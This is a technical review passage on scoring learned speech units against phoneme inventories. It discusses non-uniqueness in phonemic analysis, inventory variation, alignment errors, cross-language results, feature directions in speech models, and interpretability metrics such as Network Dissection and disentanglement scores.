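*From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* (Duanmu, 2017) illustrates the argument with ten syllables: pa, ta, ka, ha, sa, pha, tha, kha, tsa and tsha. The h after a consonant is a puff of air, and ts is an affricate, a stop that ends in a hiss. Two linguists could analyze the same recordings of these syllables differently. One who treats ts as /t/ plus /s/, and the puff of air as /h/, needs only five consonants, but tsha then has three consonants before its vowel. One who treats each of these combinations as a single sound needs ten consonants, but every syllable is then one consonant and one vowel.

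Linguists can also count the "ch" of "chip" as one phoneme or two. It starts like a /t/ and ends like the "sh" of "ship", written /ʃ/, which is a reason to count it as two. But apart from a few borrowed words such as "tsar", English words don't begin with a stop followed by a hiss, so a two-phoneme "ch" would be an exception. People also time "why choose" and "white shoes" differently, although a linguist who prefers two phonemes can attribute that to the word boundary. Duanmu gives similar cases from published work. Wiese counts each of the four German affricates as one phoneme, while Kohler counts each as two. Swadesh treated each English diphthong, such as the vowel of "buy", as one phoneme, while Trager and Bloch treated it as two.

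Linguists sometimes disagree about how to group sounds into phonemes rather than where to divide speech into segments. The Mandarin palatals, such as the consonant that begins "Xi'an", never occur in the same contexts as the series that includes [ts] or the series that includes [k]. They could be allophones of either series, or separate phonemes. Fu (1982), in *'Non-uniqueness' Dies Hard*, applied newer ideas to this case and concluded that the problem remained unresolved. Duanmu avoids it by treating the y-like glide after a palatal as part of the consonant. Under this analysis, the Chengdu Chinese words for "sharp" and "dry" are [tɕan] and [kan], which differ only in their first consonant, so [tɕ] must be a phoneme. Whether the palatal counts as a separate phoneme therefore depends on an earlier decision about the glide.

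Duanmu compares four analyses of Chengdu Chinese, leaving out tones. The table shows how each one divides the word for "wear".

| Analysis | "Wear" | Phonemes |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | t, s, h, u, a, n | 19 |
| Traditional Chinese syllable parts | tsʰ, u, an | 35 |
| Consonants and whole vowel sequences | tsʰ, ua, n | 42 |
| Glide as part of the consonant | tsʰʷ, a, n | 46 |

The one-to-one track of *DiscoPhon* requires one unit per phoneme plus one for silence, so a system would have either 20 or 47 units, depending on this choice.

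Duanmu replies to Chao that linguists can judge every analysis by the same criteria, such as rhyme, economy and whether it explains why some syllables are missing. For example, the standard Mandarin words for "full" and "egg", [man] and [lwan], rhyme. If the "wa" in the second word is a single vowel, the two words share only their final /n/, and the rhyme is hard to explain. If the [w] belongs to the consonant, both words end in /a/ and /n/. Duanmu chooses the analysis with 46 phonemes on grounds like these.

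This is good evidence that some analyses explain more of a language than others, but weaker evidence that the answer key is reliable. In the 46-phoneme analysis, the first consonant of the word for "wear" combines a stop, a hiss, a puff of air and rounded lips. A system that sorts 20-millisecond frames will probably split it into several units, regardless of the rules of rhyme. Linguists would also have to agree on the criteria for choosing an analysis and how to weight them, and Haspelmath (2024) still calls the problem unsolved in *The unsolved non-uniqueness problem and the dilemma of theoretical p-linguistics*.

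### How much published inventories differ

PHOIBLE, a database edited by Steven Moran and Daniel McCloy, collects phoneme inventories from published descriptions. Its 2019 release has 3,020 inventories for 2,186 languages. Some languages have several inventories, which differ in the number or choice of phonemes. Kabardian, a language of the Caucasus, has five, with 51, 55, 56, 56 and 63 phonemes. Lecture slides from ÚFAL (2025), a computational linguistics institute in Prague, list nine PHOIBLE inventories for English, with 39 to 45 sounds, and five for Spanish, with 25 to 45.

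These ranges overstate how much analysts disagree. PHOIBLE's editors attribute the differences mainly to the inventories describing different speakers, places and times, and the English inventories cover American, Australian, British and New Zealand accents. Some differences may only be in notation. Three of the Kabardian lists have a form of [ɮ], a buzzing kind of l, and the other two have plain [l]. No list has both, so the two symbols may well stand for the same phoneme.

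In *The Theory of Phonemic Analysis*, Peterson and Fillmore distinguish trivial differences like this one, where a rule can convert one set of symbols into the other, from differences that come from the linguists' assumptions. Renaming a phoneme doesn't change purity or PNMI, which depend only on the counts. The scores change only if the new analysis groups the frames differently.

Macklin-Cordes and Round (2020) note in *Re-evaluating Phoneme Frequencies* that two linguists with identical data may reach different analyses without either making a mistake, because they apply the many criteria differently.

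*Variation in phoneme inventories* (Anderson, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine popular collections of inventories and found considerable differences in size and transcription between inventories that supposedly describe the same language variety. Some of the differences followed from the collections' design, but much of the variation was unsystematic. When scoring learned features against an inventory, researchers can correct for a known convention, such as always counting affricates as one phoneme, but not for choices that follow no pattern.

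### Errors in the labels

Even with a settled inventory, the labels on individual frames can be wrong. Forced alignment relies on a pronunciation dictionary, which mostly lists words as people say them carefully. Many people pronounce "probably" as "probly". If the dictionary has only the full form, the aligner must still assign frames to the missing vowel and the second /b/, so some frames get labels for sounds the speaker didn't make. A dictionary can list both forms, but it can't cover every casual pronunciation.

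Dictionary labels also don't mark allophones, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether a unit that mixes /t/ and /d/ corresponds to the tap in "latter" and "ladder" or fails to separate the two phonemes.

The boundaries between phonemes are partly a matter of convention. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of speech into discrete units as an idealization, since the signal is continuous and neighbouring sounds affect each other. In "we", for example, the lips open gradually, and no single moment separates the /w/ from the vowel. An aligner's boundary error therefore measures how far its boundaries are from where human annotators chose to place them.

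Because phonemes are short, even McAuliffe and colleagues' mean errors of less than 15 milliseconds can change the labels on a sizeable share of the speech. For example, if phonemes last 80 milliseconds on average and an aligner places each boundary 10 milliseconds away from where a person would, one eighth of the speech gets a different label.

A system trained on labels from an aligner can also learn the aligner's consistent mistakes. This may explain some of the rise in PNMI when Poli, Chemla and Dupoux trained HuBERT to classify phonemes, since both the training labels and the answer key came from alignments.

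### What changing the key does to a score

In the earlier example with 100 frames of /a/, /i/ and /s/, System A put all 20 frames of /s/ in one unit, and System B split them evenly between two. Suppose a second linguist decides that ten of these frames are a separate phoneme, /ʃ/. Linguists face this choice in Japanese, where the "sh" of "sushi" can count as its own phoneme or as the form that /s/ takes before /i/. Suppose also that System B's two units happen to separate the two sounds exactly. Using the second linguist's inventory changes the labels but leaves both systems' units as they were.

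| Score | System A, /s/ only | System A, /s/ and /ʃ/ | System B, /s/ only | System B, /s/ and /ʃ/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inverse purity | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| PNMI | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Symmetric NMI | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Merging two phonemes in the answer key can never lower purity, because the count of the most common phoneme in each unit can only grow or stay the same. A coarse inventory therefore tends to make every system look purer. By the same logic, splitting a phoneme can never raise purity.

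PNMI can move in either direction. If the split adds $h$ bits to the uncertainty about the phone, and knowing the unit removes $x$ of those bits, then

$$\text{new PNMI} = \frac{I(P;U) + x}{H(P) + h}$$

Here $h$ is 0.20 bits, because a fifth of the frames are now equally likely to be either of two phonemes. System A's units remove none of this uncertainty, so its PNMI is 0.96 divided by 1.69, or 0.57. System B's units remove all of it, so its PNMI is 1.47 divided by 1.69, or 0.87. The systems tied on symmetric NMI under the old key, but System B is clearly ahead under the new one.

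### Can an imperfect key still rank systems?

A faulty answer key can favour one system over another, though the better system often still scores higher when every system is tested against the same labels.

Suppose a recording has 20 frames of /t/, 20 of "sh", 20 of "ch" and 40 of /a/. Half of the "ch" frames are the stop and half are the hiss. System D groups frames by sound alone, so it puts /t/ and the stops of "ch" in one unit, "sh" and the hisses of "ch" in another, and /a/ in a third. System E also takes the neighbouring frames into account and has a separate unit for each of the four phonemes.

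| Key | Purity, System D | Purity, System E | PNMI, System D | PNMI, System E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ch" is one phoneme | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "ch" is /t/ plus /ʃ/ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

System E is perfect if "ch" is one phoneme, and System D is perfect if it is two.

The danger is smaller in real speech than in this example, where a fifth of the frames are "ch". With about 40 phones, the uncertainty about the phone in real speech is perhaps 5 bits. Splitting a phoneme that makes up 5 percent of the frames into equal halves adds only 0.05 bits. By the formula above, that can shift the difference in PNMI between two systems by at most about 0.01.

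WavLM's PNMI was only 0.03 above HuBERT's in the SpidR comparison. Closing that gap would take at least three such splits in the key, with HuBERT's units following each one perfectly and WavLM's missing each one completely, which seems unlikely. Such splits are even less likely to close the much larger gap between clusters of simple acoustic measurements and clusters of HuBERT's activations.

Rankings with large gaps should therefore hold under most reasonable changes to the inventory. Rankings with gaps of about 0.01 may not, and comparisons between a system trained on aligned labels and one trained without them may not either. The reply also doesn't help with claims about a single system. For example, Raviv and colleagues report that a model learned 38 of 39 phonemes, a result that depends on using a 39-phoneme inventory.

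### Working with an uncertain key

The simplest remedy is to score the same units against several inventories and report the range. Merging phonemes only requires adding up rows or columns in the table of counts, but splitting them requires new labels. A rule can sometimes supply these, for example by marking /t/ as aspirated at the start of a strong syllable, but the labels then reflect the rule's predictions rather than what the speaker said. Ten independent yes-or-no decisions would produce 1,024 answer keys, so researchers should vary only the disputed decisions that affect many frames. They should also compare systems under the same key, because a coarser key can raise purity even when the units are no better.

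A benchmark that covers many languages can also convert all the inventories to the same conventions first. Macklin-Cordes and Round use a database of Australian languages that does this. Conversion makes the languages easier to compare, but the shared conventions may still be wrong, and Anderson and colleagues' findings suggest that some differences would remain.

Researchers could also measure how well human analyses agree by treating the phonemes in one analysis as learned units and scoring them against another. In the example with /s/ and /ʃ/, the three-phoneme analysis has a PNMI of 0.88 against the four-phoneme key. System B scores 0.87, so it matches that key about as well as the three-phoneme analysis does. Agreement between human analyses seems a fairer standard than a perfect score.

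Human agreement isn't a strict ceiling on a system's score, though. When the three-phoneme analysis is the key, the four-phoneme analysis gets a perfect PNMI, because PNMI doesn't penalise splitting. Symmetric NMI is 0.94 whichever analysis is the key. A system with many units, or one trained on the key's own labels, could also score higher than a second linguist would. Two linguists who follow the same textbook may agree on a convention that a third would reject.

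Researchers could go further and treat disagreement between units and phonemes as evidence about the inventory. For example, they could check whether the Mandarin palatals share units with the [ts] series or with the [k] series. But units mostly reflect how similar sounds are, so the result would be better evidence about phonetics than about which phonemic analysis is right. Revising the inventory to fit a set of units and then scoring those units against it would also be circular.

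Disagreements between the learned units and the phoneme inventory can reveal weak points in the inventory. If several separately trained systems differ from the inventory on the same distinction, and linguists also disagree about that distinction, the inventory may well be wrong. If the systems confuse English /p/ and /b/, which standard analyses keep apart, the problem is more likely in the units or the alignment.

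## Does a match in one language hold in another?

The same units can match the phonemes of one language but not those of another, because languages group sounds differently. In the *DiscoPhon* inventories of Poli and colleagues, aspirated and unaspirated /p/ are two phonemes in Mandarin and Thai but one in English.

Suppose a recording has 25 frames of [p], 25 of [pʰ] and 50 of [a]. System F has one unit for both [p] and [pʰ] and another for [a], while System G has a unit for each of the three sounds. A researcher scores both systems against an English key, in which [p] and [pʰ] are one phoneme, and a Thai key, in which they are two.

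| Score | System F, English key | System F, Thai key | System G, English key | System G, Thai key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity (PNMI) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

System F matches English perfectly but loses a distinction that Thai speakers need. System G matches Thai perfectly but splits the English /p/, and PNMI does not penalise that split. Finer units are therefore safer to use across languages, provided that someone regroups them for each language.

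In real speech, phonemes also sound different from one language to another. English speakers often begin a word-initial /b/ with little or no voicing, so a unit for plain [p] could match /b/ in an English recording and /p/ in a Thai one.

### Basque and Mandarin

Scores in *DiscoPhon* vary widely between languages. Poli and colleagues report that SpidR VP-20, with 256 units and ten hours of further training in each language, had a phone error rate of 41.34 percent in Basque and 95.98 percent in Mandarin. The two languages differ in several ways that could explain the gap, and the published scores do not show how much each difference contributes.

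Mandarin has 42 phonemes in the benchmark and Basque has 29, so Mandarin offers more chances for confusion, but the number of phonemes is a poor explanation on its own. The six test languages averaged 61.67 percent, so the four besides Basque and Mandarin, which have between 34 and 42 phonemes, averaged about 58 percent.

The distinctions a language makes may matter more. Mandarin has six pairs of consonants that differ only in aspiration. If the model's units didn't reflect aspiration, it would confuse the consonants in all six pairs. But those confusions would count as substitutions, which made up only 28 percent of the model's errors across languages. Aspiration could also cause insertions if the burst of a consonant and the puff of air after it were assigned to units with different labels. The Mandarin inventory also lists [a] and [ɑ] separately, although many linguists treat them as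 allophones of one phoneme, so a system that grouped them would lose points for a defensible choice.

Tone is another possible explanation. Mandarin speakers use pitch to distinguish words, so "ma" can mean "mother" or "horse" depending on the tone, but the benchmark's labels do not mark tones. If a model puts the same vowel into different units at different pitches, majority assignment can merge those units, but fewer of the 256 are left for other distinctions. Thai also has tones, so the same effect should appear there.

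The type of recording can't explain the gap between Basque and Chinese. Both sets of recordings come from Common Voice, where volunteers read single sentences aloud, and both were aligned with the Montreal Forced Aligner. (The German, English and French recordings are audiobooks aligned with other software, so comparisons with those languages are harder to interpret.) However, even the same aligner can be more accurate in one language than another. Basque spelling is close to pronunciation, whereas some Chinese characters have several readings, and a wrong reading puts the wrong phonemes in the alignment.

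The model's original training data may also matter. VP-20 consists of European Parliament speeches, including some in Spanish, which has the same five vowels as Basque, but none in a language related to Mandarin.

Rescoring could separate some of these causes. If a researcher merged each aspirated phoneme in the Mandarin key with its unaspirated partner, the fall in the error rate would show how much aspiration contributes. Aligning a sample by hand would show how much errors in the labels contribute.

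### Recognisers from other languages

Mandarin also came last in an older experiment with hand-placed labels. In *Exploiting Cross-Lingual Knowledge in Unsupervised Acoustic Modeling for Low-Resource Languages*, Feng (2020) ran phone recognisers for Czech, Hungarian and Russian on telephone recordings of people telling stories in five other languages. The Czech recogniser, for example, divides any speech into stretches and gives the probability of each Czech phone for every stretch. Feng turned these probabilities into as many units as the recogniser had phones and measured the units' purity, excluding silence.

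| Language | Czech recogniser | Hungarian recogniser | Russian recogniser | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.494 |
| Spanish | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.488 | 0.485 |
| Hindi | 0.443 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.419 |
| German | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.408 | 0.398 |
| Mandarin | 0.381 | 0.412 | 0.345 | 0.379 |

The language of the recording generally made more difference than the choice of recogniser. Feng points out that Japanese has the fewest phones, 29 including silence, and that Spanish is next with 38. This explains part of their advantage, because purity tends to be higher when the key has fewer categories. But Hindi scores higher than Mandarin despite having 46 phones to Mandarin's 44, so something else lowers Mandarin's score. Automatic alignment can't be the cause in this experiment.

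When Feng added a Cantonese recogniser to the three recognisers, average purity over 50 to 80 units rose by about 0.04 for Mandarin and about 0.07 for Spanish, even though Cantonese is more closely related to Mandarin.

Feng then matched each of 90 units from the four recognisers to its closest phone. Every Japanese phone was the closest match for at least one unit, but six Mandarin phones were not, including the aspirated stops [pʰ], [tʰ] and [kʰ]. Czech, Hungarian and Russian do not use aspiration to distinguish stops, but Cantonese does, so a lack of suitable categories in the recognisers does not fully explain the gap. Feng suggests that these consonants change quickly, while the method averages over each stretch of speech. This may be part of the answer, but the units did cover unaspirated stops, which also change quickly.

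Mandarin does best on another measure, however. Elsewhere in the thesis, Feng reports across-speaker ABX errors of 7.6 percent for Mandarin, 8.0 for English and 11.1 for French, using a different system on the longest recordings of the 2017 Zero Resource Speech Challenge. Feng thinks training on Cantonese speech may have helped with Mandarin. A language can come last for purity and first for discrimination, so a ranking of languages by difficulty holds only for a particular system and score.

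### Infant-learning models in more languages

Schatz and colleagues' simulation of infants learning English and Japanese tested one contrast closely. *Infant phonetic learning as perceptual space learning*, by Matusevych, Schatz and colleagues, tested the same mixture model on two more contrasts that have been studied in infants. One is between the first consonants of the Mandarin syllables "xi" and "qi", which Mandarin-learning infants tell apart better than English-learning infants by 10 to 12 months. The other is between the Catalan vowels [e] and [ɛ], which Catalan-learning infants distinguish at 8 months and Spanish-learning infants do not. A model passes if the version trained on the language with the contrast makes significantly fewer ABX errors than the version trained on the other language.

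The researchers also tested four neural networks. The most successful one compresses a recording of a word into a single vector and is trained to rebuild a different recording of the same word from it. Its training relied partly on labels, because the researchers used transcripts to find pairs of recordings of the same word.

| Contrast | Training languages | Errors, mixture model | Errors, best network |
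|---|---|---|---|
| English /r/ and /l/ | English, Japanese | 10.0%, 14.1% | 13.4%, 19.2% |
| Mandarin "xi" and "qi" | Mandarin, English | 19.2%, 21.1% | 25.9%, 30.5% |
| Catalan [e] and [ɛ] | Catalan, Spanish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Both models therefore passed on two of the three contrasts, while the other three networks passed on one or none. Noisy data may explain part of the failure on Catalan, since even a recogniser trained on Catalan transcripts had an error rate of 31.5 percent. But a recogniser trained on Spanish had an error rate of 41.4 percent on the same test, so the recordings contain the difference that the other models missed.

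Matusevych and colleagues warn against comparing error rates between rows, because the rows differ in the amount of training speech and the number of speakers. The same caution applies to most comparisons between languages in this field.

They also grouped the two successful models' representations of English, Japanese and Mandarin phones into as many clusters as there were phones. On average, the clusters were less homogeneous and less complete than those from a supervised recogniser. This suggests that in Mandarin, as was found earlier for English and Japanese, a model can reproduce infants' discrimination without clear phoneme categories.

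How a model learns also affects whether experience with one language makes it worse at another. Yoo (2026), in *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing*, trained small networks on 11 hours of English speech to children and varied only the training task. Some networks filled in hidden parts of the sound, and others predicted the next frame by picking it out from decoys. In the first layer, the filling-in task lowered ABX accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on English and 1.6 on Mandarin, while the prediction task raised it by 1.9 and 3.5 points. The two tasks had opposite effects on Mandarin in all ten repetitions.

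Under the filling-in task, accuracy fell by 4.6 points on Mandarin contrasts that English lacks, such as those involving tone or aspiration, and by 1.4 points on contrasts that the two languages share. Learning English does not fully explain the larger drop, because accuracy on Mandarin still fell by 4.7 points when Yoo trained networks on Mandarin read speech instead. Averaged over English, French and Mandarin, training on the test language gave an advantage of only about 2.2 points. The rest of the decline came from the Mandarin test, either its contrasts or its recordings. The result may not apply to large models, because phonemes were slightly harder to tell apart in the first layer of networks trained on the filling-in task than in the raw sound, and only slightly easier in networks trained on the prediction task.

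Earlier results were mixed too. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reviews tests in which HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 showed no advantage for the language they were trained on, while contrastive predictive coding became worse at distinguishing foreign speech sounds only when it was trained on clean speech.

### Phonological features across 96 languages

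Phoneme inventories differ between languages, but the properties that distinguish phonemes, called phonological features, recur. Voicing, for example, separates [b] from [p] and [d] from [t]. Other features include nasality, aspiration, lip rounding and tongue height. A model could therefore represent these features in a way that works in every language, even if no single set of units could match every inventory.

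Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested this with 19 phonological features in English and 95 other languages. The English recordings came from TIMIT, and the others from VoxAngeles, which covers 21 language families and is based on an archive of phonetic recordings. For each stretch of sound labeled as a phone, they averaged a speech model's frame vectors into a single vector $\mathbf{r}$.

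If voicing is a fixed direction in the model's space, subtracting [t] from [d] should leave that direction, and adding it to [p] should give something close to [b]. The researchers listed every set of four phones whose features form such an analogy, using only phones that occurred at least 50 times. This gave 236 sets for English and 468 for the other languages.

They measured closeness with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and averaged it over random recordings of each phone. An analogy succeeds if it falls between two baselines:

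$$\overline{\cos}(\mathbf{r}_b, \mathbf{r}_{\text{other}}) < \overline{\cos}(\mathbf{r}_b, \mathbf{r}_p + \mathbf{r}_d - \mathbf{r}_t) < \overline{\cos}(\mathbf{r}_b, \mathbf{r}'_b)$$

The lower baseline compares [b] with random other phones, and the upper one compares it with other recordings of [b]. The 99 percent confidence intervals of the three averages must not overlap.

| Representation | Analogies satisfied, English | Analogies satisfied, 95 other languages |
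|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Simple acoustic measurements | 19% | 19% |

All three speech models had learned only from English. Of the 468 analogies from other languages, 316 involve at least one phone missing from the English set. WavLM failed on only about 33 analogies altogether, so it must have satisfied at least about 90 percent of those 316.

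HuBERT did slightly better than WavLM in English but far worse in the other languages, so a good result in one language does not guarantee a good result in others. Choi and colleagues say they can't tell from their results what causes the differences between models. HuBERT was trained only on audiobooks, while WavLM was also trained on spontaneous speech and trained to ignore added noise. The archive recordings probably sound quite unlike audiobooks, so some of HuBERT's drop in performance may come from the recordings rather than the languages.

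The analogy test is also fairly lenient. Most random phones are very different from [b], whereas [p] and [d] already resemble it. An analogy could therefore beat the lower baseline even if its result was closer to [p] than to [b]. Simple measurements could also do much better than the table shows. When the researchers isolated each phone's audio before measuring it, the success rate rose to 67 percent in English and 50 percent in the other languages, above HuBERT's 45 percent.

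A second test addresses part of this problem by comparing differences between pairs of phones that share a contrast, such as [d] minus [t] and [b] minus [p], with differences between shuffled pairs. The speech models again did better than the simple measurements, though they did less well on phones absent from English. This test could use only 36 sets of phones for English and 112 for the other languages.

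### Changing a feature and listening to the result

Choi and colleagues also tested whether moving along a feature's direction changes the sound in the expected way. They computed each direction as the average vector of phones with the feature minus the average vector of phones without it:

$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{r} \mid \text{feature present}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r} \mid \text{feature absent})$$

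They then trained a vocoder, a network that turns vectors back into sound, on WavLM's final layer. For each of 3,000 recordings, they chose a phone, added $\lambda\mathbf{v}$ to its frames with a random $\lambda$ between −5 and 5, and resynthesised the speech. They then measured the acoustics of the result to see what had changed. For example, rounding the lips lowers a vowel's second resonance, so a larger $\lambda$ for the rounding vector should lower it too.

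All eight features the researchers tested moved the measurements in the expected direction in English, and the trends were nearly identical in held-out languages. The changes were gradual. For example, a larger $\lambda$ for voicing made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier in a [b]. The rounding direction from English also worked on the vowel [i], although English has no rounded vowel in that position. When they repeated the experiment with simple acoustic measurements in place of WavLM's vectors, the changes had little or no relation to $\lambda$.

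This is stronger evidence than the analogies because it involves an intervention. But rounding and backness both lower the second resonance, so a fall in that resonance alone does not show which of the two the direction represents. The directions for nasality, voicing and sonority (the resonant quality of sounds like /m/ and /l/) also point partly the same way, which is reasonable because nasal sounds are normally voiced. And because the experiment used a single vocoder, some of the effects could come from the vocoder rather than from WavLM.

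The researchers computed every direction by averaging over phones whose features, such as voicing, were already labelled. The study therefore shows that WavLM encodes voicing in a form that a simple calculation can recover, but not that k-means, a sparse autoencoder or any other unsupervised method would isolate it. The direction also depends on which labelled phones are used. A direction computed from a single pair, such as [b] and [p], had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the direction computed from all the data, probably because the two phones in a pair often differ in more than one feature.

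Directions like these can be computed with very little labelling, however. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, built a phone recogniser from such directions. It measures how strongly each feature is present in a frame and picks the phone whose standard list of features fits best, so it can name phones that never occurred in its training data. Performance hardly changed when they computed the directions from 18 English sentences, less than a minute of speech, instead of 4,620.

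On VoxAngeles, with the true boundaries supplied, the recogniser's error was 6.4 for phones that occur in the English data and 9.4 for phones that do not. The score gives partial credit for phones that share features, and 0 is perfect. When the recogniser had to find the boundaries itself, its overall error was 24.3, close to its 22.9 on English. A network fine-tuned on the same English data had an error of 7.2 on English and 22.4 on VoxAngeles. The network's error rose far more than the recogniser's, but was still slightly lower in the other languages.

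Training on more languages doesn't necessarily help. The multilingual model XLS-R was not consistently better than wav2vec 2.0 at finding boundaries, and WavLM, which was trained only on English, was best. Bharadwaj and colleagues left out tones, one of the main suspected causes of the Mandarin scores, so the results do not show whether this approach could handle tones.

Features thus seem to carry over between languages better than phoneme categories do, at least in WavLM. But even if a recogniser correctly labels one sound [p] and another [pʰ], its labels don't show whether the sounds are one phoneme or two. That depends on whether the difference between them distinguishes words in the language, which someone has to work out for each language.

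### Shared and language-specific latents in text models

Language models train on text in many languages, so similar questions arise for their SAE latents. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that represent the same grammatical concept in several languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a mainly English model, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. Unlike the directions for phonological features, these latents were learned from unlabelled text, and the researchers used labels only to find the relevant ones.

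The labels came from sentences in 23 languages, with every word annotated for grammar. For each pair of concept and language, such as gender in French, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations. They then estimated how much each latent influenced the classifier's output, kept the 32 most influential latents, and compared these sets across languages.

Pairs of languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 latents. This is an overlap of 50 percent, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

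To test whether the shared latents mattered, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages. The accuracy of the classifiers for Llama 3 fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64 percent, so a fairly small group accounted for most of the drop.

Some latents may influence grammar in general rather than one concept. Different concepts shared an average of 13.9 percent of their multilingual latents, and masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6 percent. Some overlap is expected because masculine and singular often appear together in a single word form, such as the French pronoun "il", but it means that a latent shared between French and Hebrew may not represent gender alone.

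Other studies look for latents specific to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares latents on translations of the same sentences into ten languages, which keeps the meaning roughly constant. It scores each latent by how specific its activity is to one language. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top four latents for each language scored higher than a random latent, and in most languages the top latent scored well above the rest.

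*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) selects latents by how often they are active in each language. It finds many language-specific latents, mostly in the middle and late layers, and they identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses SAEs for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to study how a model determines the language of its output.

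A model can have both kinds of latent, one for plural nouns in any language and another for French text. But neither kind shows what happens when two languages divide the same range of meanings differently, as languages do with sounds when one treats [p] and [pʰ] as the same sound and another treats them as two. The language-specific latents mostly indicate which language a text is in. The overlap scores compare concepts that have the same name in the annotations, but what that name covers can differ between languages.

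English, for example, uses the plural for two or more things, while Arabic has a separate form, the dual, for exactly two. An overlap between the latents for the English and Arabic plurals does not show whether the shared latents treat two things as plural in Arabic. Researchers could check whether these latents are active on Arabic duals. If they are, the latents follow the English division and would score well against English labels but mix two categories in Arabic. If they are active only for three or more things in Arabic but for two or more in English, the model has adapted the concept to each language. The dual has its own word ending, so the test would also need sentences in which only the context shows that there are two things.

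## How has interpretability matched features to labelled concepts?

To tell whether a latent follows the English plural or the Arabic one, researchers need a score for how well one latent matches one labelled concept. They can't get this score from the table of units and phones, because several latents can be active on the same token.

### Overlap with labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a score of this kind for networks that process images. Each neuron in these networks (strictly, each channel of a convolutional layer) has a map of how active it is at each position in an image. The researchers combined several labelled image datasets into one, called Broden, in which most labels apply to individual pixels. They tested every neuron against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.

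For each neuron $k$, they set a threshold that its activity exceeded at only 0.5 percent of positions across the collection. They enlarged its map to the size of the image $x$ and marked the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

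Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 800, and the two regions share 300. Together they cover 1,500 pixels, so the score is 300/1,500, or 0.20. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and gave it only its best-scoring label. They scored each layer by the number of different concepts with at least one detector. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

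A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a neuron and a label each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only about 77. The neurons that Bau and colleagues show as examples on the project's website score higher, between about 0.09 and 0.29. But the threshold is hard to reach for concepts that cover large regions. If a concept covers more than an eighth of the image area, a neuron that marks half a percent of the area can't reach 0.04, even if every pixel it marks is correct.

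The researchers checked the labels by asking people whether each one described most of the image patches that activated its neuron. They used only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones. Broden had too few colours and textures to describe most of the early neurons, so a low score could mean that Broden lacked the right concept.

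Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the layer's activation space. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of a layer, which mixes them without losing information. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. A layer can therefore contain all the information about a concept without having any single feature that matches it. This test would be uninformative for k-means units, because k-means uses only the distances between points, which a rotation doesn't change.

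### One dimension for each factor

Network Dissection measures whether some neuron matches a concept, but not whether that neuron also matches other concepts or whether the concept is spread over several neurons. Research on disentanglement measures both of these properties. It studies models that compress data into a short list of numbers, called a code, in which each number is meant to track one factor that varies in the data.

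Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, generated 200,000 images of a teapot from five known factors: two viewing angles and three colour values. They trained several models to produce ten-number codes without access to the factors, then trained predictors to recover each factor from the code. The predictors supply a matrix $R$, in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$. With $K$ factors and $L$ dimensions, and with each factor's importances scaled to add up to 1, the scores are

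$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

Disentanglement, $D_i$, is 1 if dimension $i$ matters for only one factor. Completeness, $C_j$, is 1 if factor $j$ depends on only one dimension. The overall disentanglement score weights each dimension by its total importance, and the overall completeness score is a simple average over factors. Here is an example with two factors and four dimensions:

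| Dimension | Importance for angle | Importance for colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Disentanglement is 1, because no dimension serves both factors. Completeness is 1 for angle and 0.5 for colour, or 0.75 overall.

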